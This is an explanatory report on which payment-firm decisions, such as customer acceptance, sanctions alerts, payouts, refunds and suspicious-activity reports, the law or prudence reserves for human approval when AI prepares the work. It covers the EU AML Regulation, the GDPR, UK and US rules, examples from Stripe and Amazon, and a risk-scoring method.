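# Which payment decisions to reserve for people when AI prepares the work: settlement, refunds, sanctions and business-customer checks

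## The payment actions and the part AI plays in them

A payment firm takes money from one party and passes it to another, such as from a shopper to a shop, from a company to its supplier, or from a worker abroad to a family at home. Card processors and money transmitters both do this, and US law regulates many of those that are not banks as money services businesses. These firms also have to find out who their customers are, keep sanctioned persons out and tell the authorities when they suspect a crime. Most of that work is reading, comparing and writing, and firms now give a good deal of it to AI. Each firm then has to decide whether the software may accept a customer, let a payment through or send a refund on its own, or whether a person has to agree first.

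### One customer, from application to refund

Suppose a company that sells espresso machines online wants to accept cards and applies to a payment firm. The firm begins KYB ("know your business"), which means checking a business customer's identity, owners, activity and risk before and during the relationship. Staff or software collect the registration papers, identify the beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the company) and ask what it sells and where its money comes from. Stripe's *Anti-Money Laundering (AML) checks* lists a risk assessment as the next step, followed by deeper checks if the company looks risky. These may include a search for bad press and a sign-off from senior management.

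The firm also runs sanctions screening, which compares the names of the company, its directors and its owners with lists of sanctioned persons and places. A close resemblance produces an alert, the term for any possible match or unusual pattern that a system raises for a decision. Often the alert is a false positive because a director only shares a name with somebody on a list.

No money has moved yet. The first change is legal: when the firm accepts the application, the company becomes a customer with a contract, and the firm becomes responsible for monitoring it. A refusal changes less legally, but a shop that no processor will accept cannot take card payments.

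Then the shop sells its first machine. The buyer's card payment goes through clearing, in which the institutions exchange and reconcile the details, and then settlement. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from CPMI, a committee of central banks, defines settlement as the discharge of an obligation under the terms of the underlying contract. Settlement happens twice in a card sale. The buyer's bank pays the payment firm through the card network, and the payment firm later pays the shop. The second transfer, called the payout, matters more here because the payment firm decides when to send it.

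Between the two transfers, the shop's money is an entry in the payment firm's books. Settlement usually takes two or three days from the sale, according to Stripe's *Payouts explained*. New customers wait longer. Their first payout typically arrives 7 to 14 days after their first live payment, according to Stripe's *Receive payouts*, and later for some industries, countries and risk levels. Stripe attributes the delay to local regulation and the risks of providing credit. A firm that pays the shop before buyers have received their machines is providing credit, because it has advanced money against sales that may still be reversed.

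The payout also brings finality, after which the sender can no longer revoke the payment. CPMI calls final settlement "irrevocable and unconditional" and a "legally defined moment", and contrasts it with a provisional transfer, which one party still has the right to take back. After final settlement, the firm can ask the shop to return the money or sue for it, but it cannot cancel the transfer.

The checks continue after the payout. In May 2026, GARP, an association of risk managers, published an example of a merchant that passes every registry check in January but has a new director and a new registered address by March. Most such changes are innocent. Transaction monitoring, which looks for odd patterns in the payments themselves, also turns up many innocent cases, on a larger scale. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and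 Wang, 2025) reports that false positives in traditional rule-based systems often exceed 95%. If an investigator looks into an alert and still suspects a crime, the firm files a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to the national financial intelligence unit. Filing moves no money and the customer does not learn of it, but it is a legal act because it puts the suspicion on record with an authority.

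Finally, a buyer sends a machine back and wants a refund. Refunding a settled sale means making a new payment from the shop to the buyer, and the original sale stays in the books. The refund normally comes out of the shop's balance with the payment firm. If the firm has already paid that balance out, the money has to come from elsewhere, and if the shop has vanished, the firm may well have to cover the refund itself.

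### Preparation and approval

Each of these stages ends in an action that changes something outside the software, such as money leaving an account or a company becoming a customer. Preparation is the earlier work of collecting evidence, scoring and recommending. It changes nothing outside the software by itself and does not include the power to carry out the decision. Approval is an authorised person's act of allowing a specific action to take effect. A reserved action is one that software may prepare but that takes effect only after approval.

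| Action | What changes when it takes effect | What goes into its preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Accept, refuse or exit a business customer | Legal status: a contract begins, fails to begin or ends | Registry extracts, ownership chart, risk score |
| Decide a sanctions alert on a payment | The money travels on, or the firm blocks it (freezes and holds the funds) or rejects it (refuses the payment and returns it) | Comparison of names, addresses and dates of birth with the list entry |
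| Release a payout | Money leaves the payment firm for the shop's bank account | Reconciliation: checking that the firm's records and the bank's agree |
| File a SAR, or close the case without one | A suspicion reaches the authority, or does not | Payment history, draft of the report's narrative |
| Create a refund | Money moves from the shop to the buyer | The buyer's request, the sale record, the refund policy |

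Every row includes a negative outcome as well as a positive one, and firms easily forget the negative ones when they decide where to put a person. In Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement*, for example, a developer from the software company Portia AI builds a small demonstration agent that checks a customer's emailed refund request against a policy in a text file. If the agent decides that the customer should get the money, the program pauses, shows a person the request and the agent's reasoning, and creates the refund only if that person types "y". If the agent decides against a refund, it writes a polite email and closes the matter, so the software makes that decision without human review. The design is consistent with the developer's stated reason for the pause, which is that refunds send money out.

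The line between preparing a decision and making it can also blur partway through a file. Brex, a US company that provides corporate cards and accounts, says its onboarding agents now automatically approve some documents that staff used to review by hand, including proofs of address and bank statements. This still looks like preparation, because accepting a document does not mean accepting the customer. But a person who then approves the customer without opening the documents has in effect approved the software's conclusions about them.

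### Three uses of AI

In the oldest use, a model or matching algorithm scores a payment or a name, and any score above a threshold becomes an alert. Sanctions screening has long relied on fuzzy matching, which measures how alike two spellings are. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a US Federal Reserve Board staff paper, Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested four families of language models on the same job, judging the similarity of names and addresses. Averaged over a range of realistic thresholds, the language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and raised detection rates by 11%, but they were more than ten thousand times slower. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade, in which faster methods handle the easy cases and only the uncertain ones go to a language model. The cascade ran nearly twice as fast as the language models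 alone, with the same accuracy. They expect payments to need something like this for now, while slower work such as opening accounts could rely more on language models.

Another kind of output is the case file, which is text with evidence attached for a person to read. Language models made it possible to produce these at scale, and the best-documented example comes from Stripe, which handles about $1.4 trillion in payments a year. *Production-grade AI agents for financial compliance* (Phillippi and Cui, 2026) reports that Stripe's skilled analysts had been spending up to 80% of their time looking for documents across separate systems. The firm broke each compliance review into small questions, some of which depend on the answers to others. For each question that can be researched in advance, a language model looks up internal data, decides whether it needs more and writes an answer. A human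 reviewer sees that answer as background and must then answer the question personally. Only the reviewer's answer is used as context for later questions, so a mistake by the model can spread through the review only if the reviewer misses it. The system logs every step.

Stripe's median handling time fell by 26%, and reviewers rated over 96% of the help as useful. Stripe reported both figures itself, in a post written with its cloud supplier, Amazon Web Services. The saving is believable and modest beside that 80%, which Phillippi and Cui attribute to an early stage of the work. The helpfulness rating deserves more caution because it records reviewers' opinions of the answers, and a reviewer who doesn't notice that an answer is wrong will rate it as helpful too.

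The two uses described so far leave the payment system unchanged, but an AI agent that can call the system may change it. An AI agent is a language-model system that can call tools and take several steps towards a goal. Its risk depends on which tools it can reach. Stripe's compliance researchers are also agents, but they gather information for a reviewer. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* documents a server that lets a merchant's own agent look up payments, change customer records, cancel subscriptions, create refunds and send money. Some actions, including refunds, currency conversion and transfers out of the merchant's account, are marked "Human confirmation". When the agent attempts one, it gives its user a link. The user reads the details in Stripe's dashboard and clicks to approve, after which the agent receives a token and can try again. Requests expire after 24 hours if nobody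 approves them.

According to Stripe's *Treasury for agents*, the user must by default approve any agent action that moves live money. This rule addresses a payment firm's financial risks better than its legal ones. Setting up a new recipient, for instance, is not marked as needing confirmation, although it determines where a later transfer will go. The person who approves the transfer is then the first to see the destination and should check it. Stripe also allows account-specific rules that require review of other actions.

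It would be natural to suppose that the more capable the system, the less it leaves to staff. The comparison between Stripe's reviews and sanctions screening at Amazon suggests otherwise. Amazon, in an account from November 2025, says it screens some 2 billion transactions a day in three tiers. A matching engine casts a wide net, a conventional machine-learning model throws out the poor matches, and a group of language-model agents investigates what remains. One agent compares names across scripts, another compares addresses, another reads the customer's documents, and a last one writes a summary with a recommendation. Up to this point it is much the same kind of machinery as Stripe's. But at Amazon the recommendation can take effect without a person. The agents decide over 60% of the volume, and a case goes to a human investigator when their confidence falls below a set threshold. (Amazon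 also describes human involvement as "rare", which is hard to square with a remainder of up to 40%.)

Amazon reports 96% accuracy on past decisions, with 96% precision (the share of claimed matches that are real) and 100% recall (the share of real matches found). These figures are hard to reconcile. If the agents miss no real matches, every error is a false alarm, so 96% accuracy means four false alarms in 100 cases. For precision to be 96%, the other 96 cases must all be real matches, which leaves no innocent customers whom the agents correctly cleared. Even allowing for rounding, most cases would have to be real matches, which is not true of any ordinary screening queue. The figures may come from different test sets, or "positive" may mean something else here. Either way, they are weak evidence for letting software close sanctions alerts, and an auditor who sees them in a vendor's presentation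 should ask for the underlying counts.

### Two reasons to reserve an action

A firm may reserve an action for people because a legal rule requires a person to take or review it, or because the firm judges that an error would be too harmful, even where the law allows automation. Phillippi and Cui defend leaving the answer to a person at Stripe on grounds of oversight and accountability and cite no rule that demands it, so their case seems to fall under the second reason. PYMNTS's 2026 trade press article *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* seems to fall there too. The executives expect software to take over routine approvals, while employees keep the decisions that require explaining, making an exception or accepting an unusual exposure. They would give the software more authority as evidence of its performance accumulates.

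That last step is open only where the firm has reserved the decision for a person on its own judgement. Good test results are a reason to relax the firm's own precautions, and bad ones a reason to tighten them, but no error rate releases a firm from a statute that requires a person. Firms that record only "human approval required" lose track of whether the requirement comes from the law or from their own judgement. A product team then removes an approval because the software has performed well for a year, and learns from a financial supervisor that the law required it. Probably more often, people come to treat a sensible precaution as "a regulatory requirement" that no one can trace to a regulation, and staff keep clicking through approvals that protect nobody.

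## Which decisions the law reserves to people

A compliance lead tracing an approval back to a regulation needs to know what sort of duty the regulation creates. Some rules require a person to intervene in a particular decision. Many more hold the firm, or an officer it has appointed, responsible for the decision but don't specify how the firm must reach it. Others let software decide if the firm follows certain controls, such as giving the customer reasons afterwards. Only the first kind of rule makes something a reserved action by law, though an officer who is responsible for a decision may still choose to review it first.

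The clearest rule requiring a person is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), or AML Regulation. It entered into force in July 2024 but applies to payment firms only from 10 July 2027. Until then, they follow an older directive, which each member state has written into its own law with some variations.

### Article 76(5), clause by clause

Article 76(5) of the AML Regulation allows firms to adopt decisions that result from automated processes or from processes involving AI systems, subject to conditions on data, human intervention and the customer's right to an answer. This wording covers a simple rule-based risk score as well as a language model, so a firm can't avoid the article by calling its system a rules engine.

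Under point (a), the system may process only data that the firm obtained under Chapter III of the Regulation, which covers customer due diligence, the law's name for checks such as KYB. Registry extracts and ownership charts clearly qualify. The customer's payment history seems to qualify too, because due diligence includes monitoring transactions. Chapter VI, not Chapter III, lets firms pool information in partnerships, so on a literal reading a model that uses partnership data is not allowed to produce these decisions. The same applies to a model that uses browsing data collected by the marketing team.

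A language model's output also depends on its training data. If a model marks a company as risky because that data included a news story about the director, the firm using the model has arguably relied on information it never obtained under Chapter III. A sensible precaution is to require a supporting document in the customer's file for every fact in a recommendation.

Point (b) contains the human requirement. It covers any decision:

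- to enter into a business relationship with a customer, or to refuse to;
- to maintain a business relationship, or to refuse to;
- to carry out an occasional transaction for a customer, or to refuse to;
- to increase or decrease the extent of due diligence on a customer.

Each of these must be subject to "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision". The article does not define that phrase, but a person can fulfil its stated purpose of ensuring accuracy only if they can assess the decision and change it. A firm has to test whether its reviewers actually do so.

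The second item in the list simplifies the law's wording, which is "to enter or refuse to enter into or maintain a business relationship". This may cover a decision to maintain a relationship, or only a refusal to maintain one. Ending a relationship is surely included, since it would be strange to protect applicants but not existing customers. But firms also review existing customers periodically, and most reviews end with no change. If the law covers decisions to maintain a relationship, a person must make the decision in each of those reviews too.

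It is also unclear whether a person must review applications that run out of time. Article 21 bars a firm from starting a relationship if it cannot complete its due diligence. If the espresso company from the first section never uploads its registration papers, a person has little to assess, and demanding a review would be pedantic. Closing the file looks much more like a refusal if the company uploads papers and the software rejects them as inadequate, because that rejection involves a judgement.

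Point (c) gives the customer, including a company, an explanation of the decision and a chance to challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicion. The European Union also requires firms to record their due diligence decisions, including refusals, with the supporting documents and justifications, and to keep these records for five years. A firm that has stored only a score of 82 will struggle to explain a refusal to the company or to a supervisor.

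The list under point (b) does not include settlement, refunds or the closing of alerts. A shop already has a business relationship with its payment firm, so its payouts are not occasional transactions, and the legislators required a person's involvement when the relationship begins and ends instead of at each transfer. An ordinary refund is hardly an anti-money-laundering decision, and the rules that govern refunds mostly set deadlines.

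The rules on alerts are less simple. Point (b) does not prevent software from closing an alert, and draft monitoring guidelines from AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, accept manual, automated and semi-automated processes, according to Regulation Tomorrow's summary. But points (a) and (c), unlike point (b), do not list specific decisions, so their wording covers every automated decision that a firm takes under the Regulation. Point (c), read literally, would entitle a customer to an explanation of why the software closed an alert. That explanation would reveal that the firm had examined the customer for money laundering, which the confidentiality rules forbid it to disclose. The confidentiality rules presumably take precedence, though the exception in point (c) mentions only reports.

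Software can also take a listed decision by accident. Many monitoring systems adjust a customer's risk rating when an alert closes. If the new rating means fewer checks, the software has decreased the extent of due diligence, which is a decision that needs a person.

### Must a person see every acceptance?

Suppose the espresso company applies for an account at midnight, the software finds nothing wrong, and the account opens four minutes later. The meaning of "subject to" will determine whether this is lawful in the EU after July 2027.

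There is a respectable case that a person need only supervise the system and step in when a customer asks. Recital 150 (a recital is an explanatory paragraph before the articles) provides that firms should be able to adopt processes that enable automated individual decision-making under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. Article 22 covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing. If a person meaningfully intervened in every acceptance, none would be solely automated, and the recital would permit much less.

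The text of the article seems to support the opposite reading. It covers "any decision" and ties the intervention to the accuracy of "such a decision", which is hard to reconcile with checking one application in fifty. Point (c) already lets the customer challenge the outcome, so human intervention only after a complaint would add very little. It would also miss front companies accepted by mistake, the error that anti-money-laundering law is meant to prevent, because their owners will not ask for a review. The recital can still permit solely automated decisions outside the list, and in any case it explains the article and cannot override it.

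A middle reading would allow a person to review the decision soon afterwards, since the article does not specify when they must intervene. A firm might open the account at midnight, keep payouts switched off, and have someone examine the file by noon. The delay before the first payout leaves time to reverse a mistake. But the business customer has had a contract since midnight and may already have taken card payments, so the decision has partly taken effect before anyone reviews it.

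Neither AMLA nor the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, appears to have taken a position. In July 2026 AMLA (2026) announced joint guidelines with the Board, but these concern information-sharing partnerships under Article 75. The drafts in AMLA's *Regulatory instruments* cover topics such as due diligence, monitoring and business-wide risk assessment. Unlike several neighbouring articles, Article 76 does not require AMLA to write standards or guidelines, so a dedicated text will not follow automatically. A firm designing its 2027 process now would do best to treat acceptance as a reserved action and keep the review short for simple files.

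### Transfers at the counter

The list also includes carrying out an occasional transaction, which could matter a great deal to remitters, the firms that send workers' wages home. AMLA's *RTS on criteria for business relationships and occasional transactions* (2026), a set of draft technical standards, defines an occasional transaction as one carried out outside a business relationship. A man who walks into a shop, sends €200 to his sister and leaves has made one. If software clears such transfers, point (b) on its face requires meaningful human intervention in each decision.

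The European Union requires payment firms to carry out due diligence on occasional transfers of funds only from €1,000, unless they suspect a crime or another special circumstance applies. Below that amount, a firm may have no Chapter III data on the customer, and under point (a) the software may process nothing else. Together, the two conditions would almost prohibit automated clearance of the smallest and least risky payments. The legislators can hardly have intended this. More likely, "carry out or refuse" refers to decisions that rest on due diligence, such as refusing a €3,000 transfer because the sender's papers are inconsistent. The text does not state this limit, so a remitter that relies on it should record its reasons.

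A remitter that serves customers at a counter has the advantage that a clerk is already present. The clerk's involvement probably counts as meaningful intervention if the clerk can read why the system cleared or refused the transfer, and can stop it or call a supervisor with the power to release it. It does not count if the clerk only sees a green light and takes the cash.

An online remitter may need a person once, when the customer joins, while a shop needs one for each transfer. This is because a business relationship depends on duration or repetition, and AMLA's draft treats registration for an online service as a sign of duration, since people who register can normally be expected to come back. AMLA adds that meeting a criterion does not automatically establish a business relationship, and a walk-in customer who keeps returning can also come to have one.

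Industry bodies dislike the draft for other reasons. The Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to AMLA consultation on RTS on AMLR Article 19(9)* (2026) objects that small one-off payments could become business relationships just because the customer registered online, which would trigger due diligence. The European Banking Federation's *EBF feedback on the AMLA Draft Regulatory Technical Standard on business relationships* (2026) asks for criteria that serve as risk indicators and do not trigger obligations automatically. Both requests are reasonable, but granting them could disadvantage the associations' members under Article 76(5), because every payment that moves out of the "business relationship" category becomes an occasional transaction, and the article's list covers each of those individually. According to AMLA's *Consultation on the draft RTS on criteria for identifying business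 relationships*, the consultation has closed. The standards are still a draft and will not bind anyone until the European Commission adopts them.

### What a firm may not hand to a supplier

Article 18 of the AML Regulation deals with outsourcing, and people sometimes read it as a second human requirement. It prohibits a firm from outsourcing certain tasks under any circumstances. These include:

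- deciding a customer's risk profile;
- deciding to enter into a business relationship or carry out an occasional transaction;
- approving the criteria for detecting suspicious or unusual activity;
- approving the firm's business-wide risk assessment and its internal policies, procedures and controls.

The firm must also handle reports of suspicion itself, unless another covered firm in the same group and member state does so. It remains fully liable for everything it outsources and must be able to show its supervisor that it understands the reasoning behind the supplier's work.

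Article 18 concerns *which firm* decides to accept a customer. A payment firm that accepted customers entirely by its own software would satisfy Article 18, though it would have difficulty complying with Article 76(5). If a supplier's analyst accepted the customers, that would breach Article 18 even if the analyst had studied every file carefully and so provided ample human intervention.

Buying an AI system does not always count as outsourcing. Under recital 47, using third-party software or screening services is not outsourcing if the supplier does not itself carry out the legal requirement. A firm that buys a matching engine and runs it under its own settings is therefore not outsourcing. A supplier that hosts an AI agent, sets its instructions and sends back finished risk ratings is closer to performing the task. Under recital 48, final decisions on measures that affect a firm's policies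 and controls should always rest with the firm. At a minimum, the firm should set or formally adopt the rating criteria itself, and a supplier's default thresholds should not go live merely because nobody changed them. AMLA's guidelines on outsourcing are due by 10 July 2027, the day the Regulation starts to apply, so firms will probably have to sign contracts without them.

Article 11 does require identifiable people, but for a different purpose. A member of the management body must be responsible for compliance with the Regulation as a whole. A compliance officer must run the controls day to day and is responsible for reporting suspicious transactions to the authorities. The management body itself approves the internal policies and the business-wide risk assessment. None of these provisions requires the officer to read every case. They ensure that a supervisor who finds a thousand badly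 closed alerts knows whom to call. (Separate rules require senior managers to approve certain high-risk customers, and those do reach individual files.)

### Rules that protect individuals

The GDPR already applies, but it protects natural persons, not companies. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that rest on the person's explicit consent. Where the firm relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In those cases a human has to step in only if the person asks, which is less than Article 76(5) seems to require.

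If the espresso company is a limited company, it cannot use these protections, though a sole trader selling the same machines can. The position of directors and beneficial owners is less clear. The firm processes their personal data, but it addresses the refusal to the company, and whether the refusal affects them significantly enough depends on the case.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that Article 22 can apply to work that a supplier regards as preparation. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had produced a score for a woman whom a lender then refused. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. A payment firm that buys risk scores for sole traders and follows them nearly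 every time is likely to face the argument that the score is the decision, even if an employee clicks on each file.

From July 2027, the AML Regulation will overlap with the GDPR. Article 76(5) of the AML Regulation appears to be the kind of authorisation by EU law that Article 22 of the GDPR allows, and under recital 150 its safeguards apply in addition to those of data protection law. A firm will therefore have to satisfy both laws when the customer is a sole trader, but only the AML Regulation when the customer is a limited company.

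The UK has relaxed its rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Firms may now generally let software alone make significant decisions about individuals if they inform the person, let them make representations, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A decision counts as solely automated when there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

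The 2025 Act also created a legal basis for processing personal data called "recognised legitimate interests", which include preventing crime. A firm that relies on this basis, even in part, may not take a significant decision by automated means alone. Checks that anti-money-laundering law requires can normally rest on legal obligation instead, which avoids this restriction. Voluntary fraud scoring may not be able to, so the choice of legal basis can determine whether a firm may lawfully refuse a UK customer automatically.

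The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, but those duties do not yet apply. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of natural persons, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, and does not name money-laundering checks by private firms. Ordinary transaction monitoring and sanctions screening therefore seem to fall outside the high-risk duties. The duties do seem to cover AI that a payment firm uses to decide on cash advances to sole traders, because that decision means assessing the traders' creditworthiness. Even then, human oversight in the Act means designing the system so that people can supervise and interrupt it, which need not involve approving each decision.

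### The United States: an officer who answers

US federal anti-money-laundering law requires a programme with four elements: internal policies and controls, a designated compliance officer, employee training and independent testing (Legal 500, *AML Compliance Failures*, 2026). Money services businesses have their own version of the programme rule. None of the four elements requires a person to accept a customer, close an alert or decide whether to file a SAR, and the rest of the federal programme rules seem to have no counterpart to Article 76(5).

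FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury bureau that administers these rules, notes that the duty to establish, maintain and enforce a programme must "be performed by" persons in the United States whom regulators can reach. This provision is better understood as a limit on moving responsibility offshore than as a rule reserving decisions to people. The duty concerns running the programme and does not mention individual decisions, and "persons" need not mean human beings, since US law routinely counts companies as persons. The provision would be a problem for a firm that left its whole programme to a team abroad, whether or not that team used AI.

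The law does hold the institution accountable for results. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations in its anti-money-laundering programme and its reporting of suspicious activity, and required an independent review. Sanctions law is stricter, since OFAC, the Treasury office that enforces it, can penalise a firm that did not know it was breaking the rules. A US firm may therefore have good reasons of its own to involve a person in a decision.

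The duty to identify a company's owners also applies to fewer firms than many assume. FinCEN's Customer Due Diligence Rule covers banks, securities dealers, mutual funds and certain futures firms, but not money services businesses. On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed amendments, including one that would let institutions obtain ownership details from third parties if the customer certifies them. According to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026), the amendments would apply to the institutions that the rule already covers. A money transmitter that identifies beneficial owners often does so because its bank requires it or because of its own risk assessment.

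FinCEN's larger proposal, published on 10 April 2026, would rewrite the programme rules, including those for money services businesses, but keep the four elements. FinCEN's *Program NPRM FactSheet* (2026) explains that institutions would have to review the government's published priorities and, as appropriate, build them into their risk assessments, but only once a final rule takes effect.

FinCEN's proposed rule would encourage the use of AI. Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs* (2026) reports that FinCEN's Director would have to weigh several factors before enforcement, including whether the institution has advanced the priorities, for example by using AI effectively. The language in Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* is slightly more demanding, referring to innovative activities with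 "demonstrable outputs" that show the effectiveness of "the bank's" programme. So buying an AI tool would not be enough, and because the wording refers to banks, the same credit may not extend to money transmitters.

The proposal would also direct enforcement towards "significant or systemic" failures, so one wrongly closed alert would matter less. In practice, this may excuse human errors more often than automated ones, because software tends to repeat its mistakes. An analyst may misread a name once, but a model that mishandles a certain spelling does so in every file where it occurs, which begins to look systemic.

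None of this is law yet. Comments closed on 9 June 2026, and the Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other banking agencies in April, issued a matching proposal in July. On 26 October, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the programme rules as proposed, and there was no sign of a final rule by early December.

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, which supervises US national banks, issued new guidance with the Federal Reserve (as SR 26-2) and the FDIC on managing the risk that a model is wrong or misused. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026, Bulletin 2026-13) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also withdraws the agencies' 2021 statement on how model risk principles apply to systems for anti-money-laundering compliance.

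If a bank screened payments with a system like the one Amazon describes, the guidance would cover the conventional machine-learning model in the middle tier, but not the language-model agents that make the final decision or any purely rule-based software. The guidance is not enforceable, and non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The OCC expects it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It is not aimed at payment firms, but their partner banks may ask them questions based on its principles.

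The programme duties apply whatever tool a bank uses, so the exclusion is not permission. A bank that cannot explain how an agent closes alerts will still have to defend the results. The OCC promised in the bulletin to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future", but gave no date. Such a request would gather views without itself creating any duty.

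### The decisions by jurisdiction

| Decision | Jurisdiction | Class | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, refuse or exit a business customer | EU | A person must intervene if the decision results from an automated process; whether before acceptance takes effect is open | Adopted; applies from 10 July 2027 |
| Carry out or refuse an occasional transaction | EU | A person must intervene; open for transfers below the due diligence threshold | Adopted; applies from 10 July 2027 |
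| Increase or decrease due diligence on a customer | EU | A person must intervene | Adopted; applies from 10 July 2027 |
| Set a customer's risk profile; approve detection criteria | EU | The firm must answer and may not outsource the decision; a person must also intervene if a new profile changes the level of due diligence | Adopted; applies from 10 July 2027 |
| Report a suspicion | EU | A named officer must answer | Adopted; applies from 10 July 2027 |
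| Close an alert without changing due diligence | EU | Automation allowed, with limits on data and a duty to explain that confidentiality restricts | Adopted; applies from 10 July 2027 |
| Release a payout or create an ordinary refund | EU | Not named in Article 76(5); other payment rules apply | Not applicable |
| Take a significant decision about an individual, including a sole trader | EU | Automation allowed only under the GDPR's exceptions, with safeguards | In force |
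| Take a significant decision about an individual, including a sole trader | UK | Automation generally allowed, with information, human intervention and a right to contest; restricted for sensitive data and some legal bases | In force since February 2026 |
| Assess the creditworthiness of a sole trader with AI | EU | Automation allowed under the AI Act, with human oversight of the system; the GDPR also applies | Adopted; high-risk duties not yet applicable |
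| Accept a customer, close an alert or file a SAR | US (federal) | The firm and a designated officer must answer | In force |
| The same decisions under FinCEN's April 2026 rule | US (federal) | The firm and a designated officer must answer; effective use of AI may count in a bank's favour | Proposed |

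## Sorting actions by consequence

Article 76(5) does not name payouts or ordinary refunds, and US federal law leaves firms to decide how to approve most actions. A firm therefore has to choose where to involve a person in much of the work that moves money, and it can't have one check everything. Continuous human oversight of everything AI agents do "becomes impractical at scale", according to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), non-binding guidance from a Singapore regulator.

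A workable procedure is to list every action the software could take, set aside those the law reserves for people, and score the rest on five factors. Each action has to be specific. "Create a refund" is too broad to score, because sending $30 back to the card that paid is much safer than sending $3,000 to a bank account named in an email yesterday.

| Factor | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The firm can undo the action alone | Undoing it needs a partner who would normally agree | Undoing it depends on a stranger's goodwill, or is impossible |
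| Value at risk | Below the amount at which a review pays for itself (worked out below) | Above that amount | Above the most that one employee may approve |
| Effect on the customer | Hardly noticeable | Late money or interrupted service | The customer cannot trade or pay its bills |
| Time to find an error before it does harm | Days | Hours | Minutes or less |
| Repetition | Staff would notice after a few cases | The error could recur for a day or so | The error could reach thousands of cases unnoticed |

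Undoing an action does not always undo its effects. IMDA's framework includes the case of Dayos, a software company that sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its AI agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and access requests, because Dayos considers these fully reversible. In another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix, and the agent does not touch the last 10%, which include security changes. The sorting is sensible, but access requests look misplaced in the first group. If an agent gives an impostor access to customer files, revoking that access an hour later doesn't recover the files the impostor may already have copied.

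Time therefore has its own row. A firm can correct a shop's bank details in seconds, but that recovers nothing if a payout has already gone to the wrong account. The safest approach is to use the higher of the reversibility and time scores as a single score for permanence. Time also determines whether checking a sample afterwards can recover any money. If the firm can recover a payment for only two days but samples every two weeks, the sampling will improve later decisions but recover almost no money from the payments in the sample.

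The customer row covers harm that doesn't appear in the firm's own losses. Holding back an $8,000 payout costs the payment firm nothing but may leave the shop unable to pay its staff. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) takes a similar view in its guidelines on AI risk, issued on 7 October 2026. Financial institutions will have to consider the consequences of poor AI performance and how autonomous the system is, with stricter controls where customers have a lot at stake, as in credit decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). The guidelines do not apply yet. Some sections start to apply on 7 October 2027, and the deadline for the others is 7 October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). MAS also plans to ask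 the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on AI agents.

A firm should score each action as if nobody were checking it. MAS's draft guidelines of November 2025 asked institutions to assess risk both before and after controls, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management* explains. A firm that makes only the later assessment can rate an action as safe because a person approves it, then use that rating to justify removing the person.

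The five scores work better as conditions than as a total, which would mislead. An irrecoverable transfer of $400,000 might score 2 for reversibility, 2 for value and 0 on the other three rows, for a total of 4. A minor action that scores 1 on every row would total 5 and get more attention than the transfer. The matrix at the end of this section sets out the conditions.

### Maker, checker and limits

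Banks have long had to decide who may approve a payment. The Basel Committee, which writes standards for bank supervision, covers the subject in its current guidelines, *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021). Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The guidelines address banks and are not themselves law, so a payment firm would adopt them by choice or because its partner bank expects it to.

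Under Principle 9 of the *Principles for Sound Management of Operational Risk (PSMOR)*, sound controls require "appropriate segregation of duties", according to BIS's summary. The Association of Corporate Treasurers says the aim of segregation is that no employee should be able both to commit a fraud or error and to hide it in the usual course of their work. Maker-checker applies this to a single action by barring the person or system that prepares it from approving it.

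FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004), from a manual for US bank examiners, gives two reasons for involving a second person. One person's work checks the other's accuracy, and fraud becomes much less likely when it needs two people. In its example, a loan officer should not be allowed to pay out the loan. The Association of Corporate Treasurers describes a similar split for payments, in which a manager approves the payment and an administrator releases it to a predetermined bank account. The administrator therefore cannot redirect the money.

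Some supervisors require banks to have these controls. In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's *Article 6* (2018) requires segregation of duties and dual control, in which two people must act before an action goes ahead. Banks must also establish who may approve what and monitor whether staff keep within their limits.

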